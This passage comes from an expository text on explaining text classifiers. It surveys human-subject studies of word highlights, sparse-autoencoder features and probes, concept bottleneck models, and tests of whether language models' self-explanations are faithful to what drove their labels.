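A fairer test needs people and a model of similar ability. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used beer reviews on which people working without help were 82 per cent accurate and a neural classifier was 84 per cent accurate. About 100 people in each version of the experiment judged the same 50 reviews, with a bonus for scoring above 90 per cent, which they could not earn by copying the classifier. People who saw the classifier's label and its confidence averaged 89 per cent. Those who also saw LIME's highlights averaged 88 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The results for book reviews followed the same pattern. Some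 participants said the highlights helped them read faster, but the experiment did not measure this.

Highlights can help more when they add information that readers could not get from the text alone. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) helps people spot machine-written text by colouring each word according to how likely a language model would be to choose it. The colours raised untrained readers' detection rate from 54 to 72 per cent. That result applies to the text generators of 2019. *Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey of detection methods, reports that untrained readers did no better than chance on text from GPT-3, a later model. The colours would need a new test on current models.

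### Noticing when the model is wrong

Average accuracy can stay the same even when explanations have two opposite effects. On the beer reviews, highlighting the words for the predicted label made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the highlights improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the classifier was wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues suggest that the classifier's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who learned to rely on it less.

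One-sided highlights can also encourage people to stop reading too early. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and only the praise is highlighted, a hurried reader may miss the complaint. Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore tried highlighting the words for both labels whenever the classifier's confidence was below about 89 per cent. For the beer reviews, seven of the classifier's eight mistakes fell below this threshold. People agreed with the uncertain predictions less often, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

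*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared highlights with written reasons in an experiment where tutors and online participants made tutoring decisions with an AI system's suggestions. It measured over-reliance as how often people were wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance (p = 0.004), while highlights neither increased nor reduced it significantly (p = 0.482).

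These results are compatible with the experiments in which LIME's explanations helped people reject a faulty classifier. Those people were judging the whole classifier, and words such as "Host" made its fault obvious, whereas a single wrong prediction may rest on sensible words.

### Evidence for and against

Some researchers want displays to routinely include the evidence against a prediction. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, argue that people usually explain an answer by saying why it is better than another. They built a display around the weight of evidence, a measure Turing and Good had used. Blue bars show features that favour a class, red bars show features that count against it, and a separate bar shows the prior odds. When there are many classes, the display explains the prediction in steps, for example first why an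 illness is viral rather than bacterial, and then why it is flu rather than another virus.

In interviews, ten machine-learning practitioners used the display to explain how a model had sorted news articles into six categories. The model used 59 measurements of each article, such as its length and number of links, but not its words. Most participants answered the questions correctly, but seven of the ten struggled with prior probabilities, which most EluciDebug users had also failed to understand. Some also confused negative evidence with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the two-sided display was better than a one-sided one.

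Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, did make that comparison, though with house prices instead of text. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about six of the houses. The Brier score in the table measures the squared error of people's stated probabilities, so lower is better.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
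|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The last version gave the best decisions and took no longer than the others. But the first two rows show that hiding the prediction was enough to reduce agreement with wrong answers. Adding the evidence about the other prices hardly changed that agreement, but it led people to reject far fewer correct answers.

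The advantage also depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with showing the prediction, the last version reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6. If those changes held for a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, people would accept about 21 fewer wrong answers and reject about 59 more right ones in every 1,000 cases. The two effects would balance at about 76 per cent accuracy. Most spam filters are more accurate than that, although people might behave differently with a better model.

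Two-sided evidence can also mislead. For one house with a high true price, the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, and participants followed it and gave the wrong answer.

### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for a new text. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people do this, using 32 students and a neural classifier of film-review sentences. In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions, then guessed its predictions for new sentences. They then studied the same examples with explanations and guessed again. In the other test, they saw a sentence and its predicted label and guessed whether an edit would change that label, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose the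 sentences so that the classifier labeled half of them correctly, so students could not succeed just by giving the correct label.

Before seeing explanations, the students guessed correctly 62.7 per cent of the time. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −8.6 to +10.6. This gain was not significant, but the interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit. None of the other four methods significantly improved accuracy on text either. When the classifier predicted income from a table of personal data, LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11.3 points (p = 0.014).

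In one example, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the label to negative. LIME had given five words, including these three, weights smaller than 0.04, and its linear model had an intercept of 0.91. A student who trusted those numbers would have expected the label to stay positive.

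The students had to predict labels for new sentences from their memory of 16 explained examples. EluciDebug's users, who had done better at a similar task, could look at their chart while doing it.

### Repairing neural classifiers

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) let people switch off a neural network's learned features, since such a network has no word weights for them to adjust. Each network computed 30 features from sequences of two, three or four words, then combined them in a weighted sum. For each feature, a program used relevance propagation to find the phrases that activated it most strongly and displayed them as a word cloud, with larger type for stronger activation.

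Ten online workers looked at each cloud and said which class it suggested. If a cloud contained "love love" and "loves his" but the network used that feature as evidence of a negative review, something was wrong. The same cloud would also be suspicious in a classifier that sorted products into categories, because people can love any kind of product. To switch off features, the program changed the final calculation to

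p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

f is the list of feature values, W contains their weights for each class, b contains the biases, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Q starts as a table of ones, and setting a feature's column to zero removes that feature from the prediction. The program then retrained only the final layer.

This improved classifiers trained on biased data and classifiers tested on a different kind of text from their training data. But *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of 15 studies, reports that it worked better on obvious faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on subtler ones, such as a change in the type of product under review.

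The survey found similar limits across the field. Five of the studies used the same newsgroup collection on which Ribeiro and colleagues had tested LIME, and critics noted that simple preprocessing could remove many of the faults in such tests. All 15 studies used English, only two repaired pretrained models such as BERT, and four simulated the human feedback. Improvements were small when the model was already fairly good, and a series of sensible corrections to single predictions could make the classifier worse overall. No study measured the total resources needed to produce explanations, collect feedback and update the model. The survey found no wide use of these methods outside research.

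### Did people like it, or did it help?

Researchers often judge explanations by asking people to rate them. Hase and Bansal tested whether such ratings predicted students' accuracy. For text, a rating of 5 out of 7 instead of 4 was associated with a change in the student's accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings were of little use for predicting which explanations would help. LIME had the highest average rating on text, 4.78, but barely improved the students' predictions.

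Bansal, Wu and colleagues found the same gap between perceived and actual usefulness when one of them selected the highlighted phrases by hand. On the beer reviews, 53 per cent of participants found these explanations useful, compared with 38 per cent for LIME's, but the hand-selected phrases did not lead to significantly better decisions.

In the hotel-review experiment, participants who said the label and heatmap were useful did significantly better than those who did not. This is some evidence that the explanations helped, but it does not show that participants learned anything from the heatmap, because people who followed the SVM more often would both score higher and have more reason to call its output useful.

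In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (October 2026), Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues asked 166 people to compare two explanations of why a system had classified product reviews as fake or genuine. One highlighted words using relevance propagation, and the other was a short list of reasons written by a language model. Participants preferred the written reasons on average. On a scale from −2 (strong preference for highlights) to +2 (strong preference for written reasons), the averages were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. These are large effects by the usual standards.

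However, participants' ratings of satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, and their ratings of trust and decision support had a correlation of 0.96. The questions seem to have measured one general impression, so the score for decision support is not separate evidence that people would decide better. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither behaviour nor faithfulness. They gave the language model cues that ten people said they used to spot fake reviews, then asked it for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". Like the program that showed Anna "free", "claim" and "tickets", the language model could produce reasons that people found natural whatever the classifier had used. In the tutoring experiment, which did measure decisions, written reasons were the format that made people more likely to go along with a wrong answer.

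## Learned features in place of words

Most of the explanations in these experiments pointed to words, but some evidence does not belong to any one word. A good classifier labels the invented review "A triumph. I only looked at my watch nine times." as negative, because the second sentence makes the first ironic. The irony depends on having both sentences, since the first alone is praise and the second alone is a plain complaint. A method that scores words has to divide the verdict among "triumph", "watch", "nine" and the rest, with no entry for irony.

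Tone and topic cause the same difficulty. Graham's filter blocked the email from Egypt because the message was in capital letters, and the filter counted that one property separately for every word. A neural network may compute such a property as a single quantity. If researchers could find and name that quantity, an explanation could list a property such as "irony" beside a number.

### From internal activity to features

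At each token, a layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, produces a list of 768 numbers. Reading these numbers one at a time rarely helps, and neither does reading single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a few active features out of a large dictionary. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses such features to recognise machine-written text, gives the standard equations. If x is the list of numbers and h the list of feature activations, then

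h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|hᵢ|

The first line turns the numbers into features, and σ usually sets negative values to zero. The second line turns the features back into an approximation of the original list. Training reduces the loss. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes total activation.

Suppose x is (1.2, 1.6), the constants b₁ and b₂ are zero, and the dictionary contains the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 1.2A + 1.6B and 2C reproduce x exactly. The penalty is 2.8λ for the first and 2.0λ for the second, so training favours the single feature C. Researchers hope that a feature which reconstructs the activity with a low penalty will also correspond to something a person would recognise, although the loss does not measure this.

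After training, each feature is identified only by a number. To name one, a program collects the texts that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what they have in common. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had one language model write the descriptions and another rank them by relevance to a task. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the second model ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last.

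*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that lets users check a feature's name for themselves. For a news classifier with a feature that responds to sports statistics, the tool shows snippets that activate the feature and lets users type in their own text. It also shows how the classifier's predictions change with the feature's activation, and which mistakes the classifier makes on texts that activate the feature.

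### An additive classifier again

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on the internal activity of a larger network. Logistic regression on sparse autoencoder features produces the same kind of table as an early spam filter. With invented numbers, Anna's email might look like this:

| Feature name | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| offers and giveaways | 3.0 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
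| urgency | 1.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| message to a friend | 2.0 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| bias | | | −0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **+1.4** |

A score of 1.4 means a spam probability of 0.80. The addition is exact, so the table accurately describes how the probe computes its score. But each activation is the output of many layers of a language model, and the table does not show which words produced it. It also does not show that the language model uses these features, because a probe can find information that the model computes but does not use.

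### Are features better evidence than words?

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared such probes with simpler classifiers on tasks such as detecting harmful prompts and toxic messages. They used Google's Gemma 2 models, added up each feature's activations over all the tokens of a text, and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Logistic regression on these yes-or-no features usually had a higher F1 score than logistic regression on word counts. It also usually beat a probe on the model's raw activity at the last token.

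The features transferred between languages, but performance dropped. A toxicity classifier trained on English scored 15 to 20 per cent lower on other languages than classifiers trained on those languages, though it did better than a classifier applied to English translations. Averaged over all transfers, a probe using only 10 to 50 selected features scored higher and varied less than one using the full set, although the full set gave the best individual results.

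The comparison with raw activity was uneven because the features came from every token and the raw activity from only the last, so some of the features' advantage may come from using the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues obtained a similar result when they combined information from several tokens. In that setting, sparse autoencoders looked promising until the researchers improved the ordinary probes, which then did as well.

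Their main experiment covered 113 two-class tasks. They measured performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

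For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary probing methods, then measured its AUROC on test data. They repeated this with sparse autoencoder probes added to the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, the sparse autoencoder probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Adding them also did not help when training data was scarce, with as few as two examples, or when classes were very unequal. In direct comparisons with logistic regression on raw activity, they showed no advantage when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

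The names helped somewhat in diagnosing these failures. On two tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, keeping only the one feature out of eight whose description seemed most relevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. A third task needed all eight. Features also helped expose misleading patterns and wrong labels in the training data, but simple methods without an autoencoder found similar problems.

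Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the two studies may conflict because they used different tasks and selected their features differently. Another check is to compare the selected features with random ones, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does by also running probes on 20 randomly chosen active features. If random features do nearly as well, the names of the selected ones explain little about why the classifier works.

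### Changing the features inside the model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether scores for features predict the effect of changing those features inside the language model. They used GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 7.

Two probes were trained to classify film-review text as positive or negative from the features active at the last token. A logistic regression was right 76.1 per cent of the time, and a small neural network 73.5 per cent. The network used only the 116 features that had non-zero weights in the logistic regression and were active in at least 5 per cent of the texts.

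SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input then scored the features. For the logistic regression, all three reduce to the same formula, weight × (activation − average activation). For the neural probe, their scores can differ, and the rank correlations between them ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

To measure a feature's effect, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased its activation, converted the features back into internal activity, and ran the rest of GPT-2. They recorded how much the log-odds of "wonderful" against "awful" as the next word changed from a run in which the activity passed through the autoencoder unaltered. Using this baseline kept the autoencoder's reconstruction errors from counting as effects. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects for all 116 features. An asterisk marks a correlation that stayed significant after correction for the number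 of tests.

| Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: all three methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression: weights alone | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural probe: SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural probe: Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural probe: gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The methods agreed much better with one another than with the measured effects. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random samples of 20 features, none of the correlations was significant after correction.

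Averaging partly explains the poor results for direction. The scores in the table are averages over 2,000 texts, measured against the average activation in 100 other texts from the same collection. For the logistic regression, a feature's averaged score is its weight times the difference between its average activations in the two sets, which differ only by chance. A feature with a weight of +2 and an average activation of 0.50 in the 2,000 texts and 0.48 in the 100 scores +0.04. If its average in the 100 texts had been 0.52, it would have scored −0.04. The weight itself doesn't depend on this difference, and it predicted the direction best.

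SHAP scores for single sentences avoid this averaging and correlated better with the direction of the effect, though still weakly. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation was 0.14 for the logistic regression and 0.09 for the neural probe, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. The averaged scores correlated better with the size of the effect in the neural probe, at 0.37 compared with 0.08.

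The experiment also compares two different outputs. The scores explain how a probe classifies a review, while the interventions measure GPT-2's output for one word relative to another. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison to test the explanations against the language model itself. SHAP's explanation of the logistic regression is mathematically exact, so the low correlations show that an explanation can be correct for a probe and still describe the underlying model poorly.

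### Inserted and deleted sentiment

A low correlation could also come from an insensitive test, so Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of texts with a known difference. For some pairs, they deleted a text's only word from a list of positive and negative words. For others, they added "it was" and a word from the list to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77 per cent of the deletions and 70 per cent of the insertions.

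They then checked whether the scores identified the features whose activation had changed. Here AUROC is the chance that a changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen distractor.

| Scores | Word inserted | Word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the single text | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| Averaged scores, all three methods | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Probe weights | 0.610 | 0.503 |

The methods located inserted sentiment well but located deleted sentiment hardly better than chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion shifts many features by amounts too small to detect. The positions of the edits may also matter, because every insertion came at the end of the text, next to the token where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word could be anywhere. Testing deletions near the end would show how much of the gap comes from position.

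They also compared the probe on features with a bag-of-words logistic regression, which was right 62.9 per cent of the time, 13.2 percentage points below the probe. The activation of the top features barely correlated with the presence of a listed sentiment word (0.063 on average), so the probe was not simply counting such words. But the word classifier was a weak baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed label it a lexicon baseline, which suggests that it used only words from a sentiment list. Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word classifier, even with equal weights, had an F1 score of 0.812 on film-review sentences. The measures and data splits differ, but the comparison gives little reason to think that these features beat a well-trained word classifier.

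All these results come from one small model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task, so the figures of 0.792 and 0.520 may be quite different for a current model. The warning about agreement between methods generalises better, because a single counterexample is enough to show that methods can agree and still predict a model's behaviour badly.

### Concepts named before training

Developers can also choose the concepts before training, instead of searching a finished network for features. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model, which predicts a set of named concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Its training data need a label for every concept as well as for the final answer, and training penalises errors in both. If the last step is a weighted sum, the model again has an exact table of contributions, which, unlike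 a probe's table, describes the calculation that produces the model's own answer.

A fixed list of concepts cannot cover everything in a text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, therefore combine named concepts with unnamed ones. Their model, Steerling-8B, comes from the company Guide Labs. A separate system, Atlas, derived more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled the training text with them. Before Steerling-8B chooses a word, it splits its internal activity into three parts, so that

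score for a word = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The score is the sum of three parts. If the parts are 2.0, 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 3.0. The first part divides into one contribution per named concept. During training, the program randomly drops the remainder so that the model relies on it less.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first is agreement, which requires the scores to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it:

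|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the error that the user will tolerate. Suppose an explanation gives a concept a contribution of 1.2. If switching the concept off lowers the score by 1.2, the error is 0. If the score falls by only 0.3, the error is 0.9, and the explanation fails for any smaller tolerance. Because Steerling-8B's last step is a sum, its concept contributions pass exactly.

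The second condition, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the changes the test makes. Masking a word fails this condition in most classifiers, as Hase and colleagues had objected. Steerling-8B meets it for masked words because it was trained to reconstruct texts with random words masked. A gradient may fail the agreement condition because it describes only a tiny change. Probes and sparse autoencoders may also fail that condition because the model may not use the features they find.

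Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller controlled experiments, the concept layer lowered performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The benchmarks do not measure how well the model's explanations work for text classification. The model also uses an ordinary transformer to compute the concepts from the text, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues do not claim that people can understand that part.

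### When the name is wrong

An explanation built on features can give a feature's contribution correctly but name the feature wrongly, a problem that doesn't arise with a word such as "free". A feature called "urgency", for example, may respond to something else. In a concept bottleneck, this can happen through leakage. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution correctly predicts the effect of switching it off, but a reader would not suspect that gender had affected the answer. They therefore add separate conditions for the accuracy of the names and for the share of the prediction that the concepts cover.

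They also tested the names on people. Nine annotators saw lists of characteristic words for 100 Atlas concepts and tried to name what the words in each list had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses and judged the list incoherent or noisy in 17 per cent. In a second round, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, Atlas's names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names suit the word lists, but it does not test whether the corresponding quantities inside Steerling-8B respond only to those concepts.

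Names based on what activates a unit can also miss what the unit does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output towards "John", both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. When they examined what neurons add to the output, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

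A sensible name for a feature doesn't prove that the network has learned anything. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, review evidence that attribution methods, probes and sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative account of what the network computes.

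### From dictionaries to descriptions

Some large laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from reverse-engineering networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its team had long aimed to break networks down into understandable components, but now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

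According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one language model to describe a target model's internal activity and another to try to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description replaces the sparse autoencoder's list of features, and nobody has to name the features afterwards.

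But training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true, so a fluent one can be wrong, just as a feature's name can. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used independent methods to check what the descriptions suggested. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

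## Language models that classify text and state their reasons

A general-purpose language model can label a text without being trained for that task and explain the label in the same reply. A user can paste in a review, ask whether it is positive or negative, and request the words that mattered most, a score for every word, a reason in prose, or a version of the review edited just enough to change the label. For "A triumph. I only looked at my watch nine times.", a model might answer "negative" and explain that "a triumph" is sarcastic because the reviewer was bored.

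### A second output

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from all the text so far. If the label comes first, the model computes "negative" from the instructions and the review, then computes its reasons from the instructions, the review and the word "negative". Some results of the first calculation remain available inside the network, so the reasons may depend on them but need not. If someone typed in "positive" as though the model had written it, the model could still give "triumph" as the reason for that label, even though it had never computed the label.

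When a model writes its reasons before the label, they become part of the text from which it computes the label. The reasons can then influence the label, but something they leave out may have shaped both. For example, the name of a mail server might lead a spam filter to write that the message contains suspicious offers and then answer "spam".

Even asking for reasons can affect the label. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from film reviews. It labelled 92 correctly when they asked only for a label and its confidence, 88 when they also asked for word scores after the label, and 85 when the scores came first. Scores written after the label cannot have changed it, so the drop from 92 to 88, only four sentences, must come from the different instructions or from chance.

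### Two tests on one review

The simplest test removes the words that the model cited:

1. Ask the model for a label, then for the words that determined it.
2. Replace those words with a visible marker, such as REDACTED.
3. Start a new session and ask for the label of the altered text. The explanation passes if the label changes or the model answers "unknown".

A second test is to ask the model to rewrite the text so that its label would change, then have it classify the rewrite in a new session. In the same session, the model may answer "positive" only because it has just been asked for a positive review.

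Here are some invented results for the review about the watch, which the model originally labelled negative.

| Model's explanation | Text in the new session | New label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites "triumph" | A REDACTED. I only looked at my watch nine times. | negative | fails |
| Cites "watch" and "nine" | A triumph. I only looked at my REDACTED REDACTED times. | positive | passes |
| Small rewrite | A triumph. I only looked at my watch twice. | negative | fails |
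| Larger rewrite | A triumph. I never looked at my watch. | positive | passes |
| Complete rewrite | A wonderful film. I loved every minute. | positive | passes |

The last rewrite passes the test but doesn't show which part of the original mattered. A failed removal test can also mislead, as it can with attribution methods, because the review may repeat the same evidence elsewhere and the altered text is unnatural.

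### Early results, 2023 and 2024

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's word scores with leave-one-out deletion and LIME on the same decisions. The results below are for cases where ChatGPT gave the label before the word scores. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Source of scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Labels changed by removing the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
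| Leave-one-out deletion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

The stated scores did about as well as LIME's, which took about 20 minutes per sentence to compute. But the three methods often disagreed about which words mattered, and the test barely distinguished good scores from bad ones. Huang and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's internal probabilities, so they used the confidence it wrote in its answer, usually a round number. Removing a single word left this number unchanged for 54.5 per cent of words when the label came first, and for 82.6 per cent when the scores came first. ChatGPT's confidence that one review was positive was still 0.80 when little remained of the review except "One of the" and "movies".

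The word scores were also round numbers. Sentences averaged 18.2 words but only 5.69 different scores when ChatGPT gave the label first, and 2.72 when it gave the scores first. When Huang and colleagues supplied examples with more precise scores, ChatGPT copied them. One example gave "great" a score of 0.825, and ChatGPT gave "great" exactly 0.825 in a new review, so it seems to have been imitating the example rather than measuring the word's effect.

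In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) let models answer "unknown" instead of using numerical confidence. They tested five versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 25,000 film reviews and three smaller collections. No type of explanation worked best for every model. On the film reviews, rewriting the review worked best for Llama 2, listing words for Mistral, and blanking out words for the larger Falcon model. The larger Llama 2 model's word lists did poorly on film reviews but well on two other tasks, including deciding whether a statement follows from a paragraph.

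One of their examples shows that a successful rewrite may reveal little. A reviewer had called a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly "awful", partly because it seemed to be set in America. When asked to make as few edits as possible, Llama 2 wrote an almost entirely new review. With a different instruction, it stayed closer to the original but also swapped "Australian" and "American". Both rewrites counted as successful because they changed the label.

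### Larger models, better rewrites

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) repeated the rewriting test with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The table shows how often a model changed its own label after rewriting a film review. The model rewrote the review from a fresh prompt, in the same conversation as its first label, or after listing the important words, and it always labelled the rewrite separately.

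| Model and parameters | Fresh prompt | Same conversation | Words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 79.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82.4% | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 16.6% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 64.8% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 92.0% | 93.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94.0% | 84.9% | 82.9% |

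Across both tasks, the second of which used sentence pairs, each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Listing words first made the edits look more sensible without reliably making them more effective. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the share of edits that fell within evidence marked by people from 43 to 60 per cent, but lowered the share of rewrites that changed the label by almost 10 points. Compared with a fresh prompt, listing words first raised the success rate in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in 9.

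A rewrite that changes the label may change far more than necessary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this excess using short descriptions of people and houses instead of free text. Each description had only two to four features, so they could run the model on every combination and find the smallest change that would alter its answer. When asked for any change that would do so, OpenAI's o3 always succeeded. But when raising a house's value above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed 46 per cent of the time. When asked for the smallest change, it succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time. The other models showed the same trade-off between altering the answer and keeping the change small. Martens and Provost's search for minimal word sets avoids this problem by running the classifier after each removal, whereas the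 language model here has to predict which changes would alter its own answer.

### Cited words against measured words

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, compared stated and measured importance more directly. They asked Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, to name the one word that most affected its label for each of 1,000 short social-media posts. They also used leave-one-out deletion to find the most influential word. For the smaller version of Tulu 2, removing the word the model named changed the label in 12.4 per cent of cases, while removing the word found by deletion changed it in 34.2 per cent. The comparison favours the word found by deletion, because it was chosen by a very similar test, but it shows that the model often missed a more influential word.

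Doi and colleagues trained the smaller model to name the measured words, which raised its success rate on new posts from 12.0 to 30.0 per cent. When they trained it on the correct sentiment labels instead, the rate was 12.6 per cent, so practice at the task itself did not produce better reasons.

*Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (Tan, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used an easier test with newer models. The researchers masked the words that GPT-4o had cited, then asked it to fill the gaps so that the sentiment would reverse. Masking three cited words was enough in 93 per cent of product reviews, which averaged 11 words, but in only 44 per cent of film reviews, which averaged 213 words. Without a comparison with random words, these figures are little evidence of whether the citations were good. GPT-4o might reverse an 11-word review by putting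 "not" in one of the three gaps, even if the masked words had mattered little.

### An influence the reasons leave out

Both tests may fail to detect that the reasons omit something important. In a third test, the tester adds a possible influence and checks whether the reasons include it. Suppose the tester adds the name of the suspicious mail server to the header of Anna's email, and the label changes from legitimate to spam. If the reasons include only "free" and "tickets", they omit the server name that changed the label.

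A good explanation should also avoid blaming additions that had no effect. Suppose the tester makes 100 such additions, one per message, with these invented results:

| | Reasons mention the addition | Reasons omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Label changed | 15 | 5 |
| Label stayed the same | 20 | 60 |

Looking only at the first row, the reasons disclosed 75 per cent of the real influences. But a model that mentioned every addition would score 100 per cent on that measure. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, therefore used the correlation between influence and mention. Here it is

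(15 × 60 − 5 × 20) / √(20 × 80 × 35 × 65) = 0.42

Mentioning everything, or nothing, scores 0.

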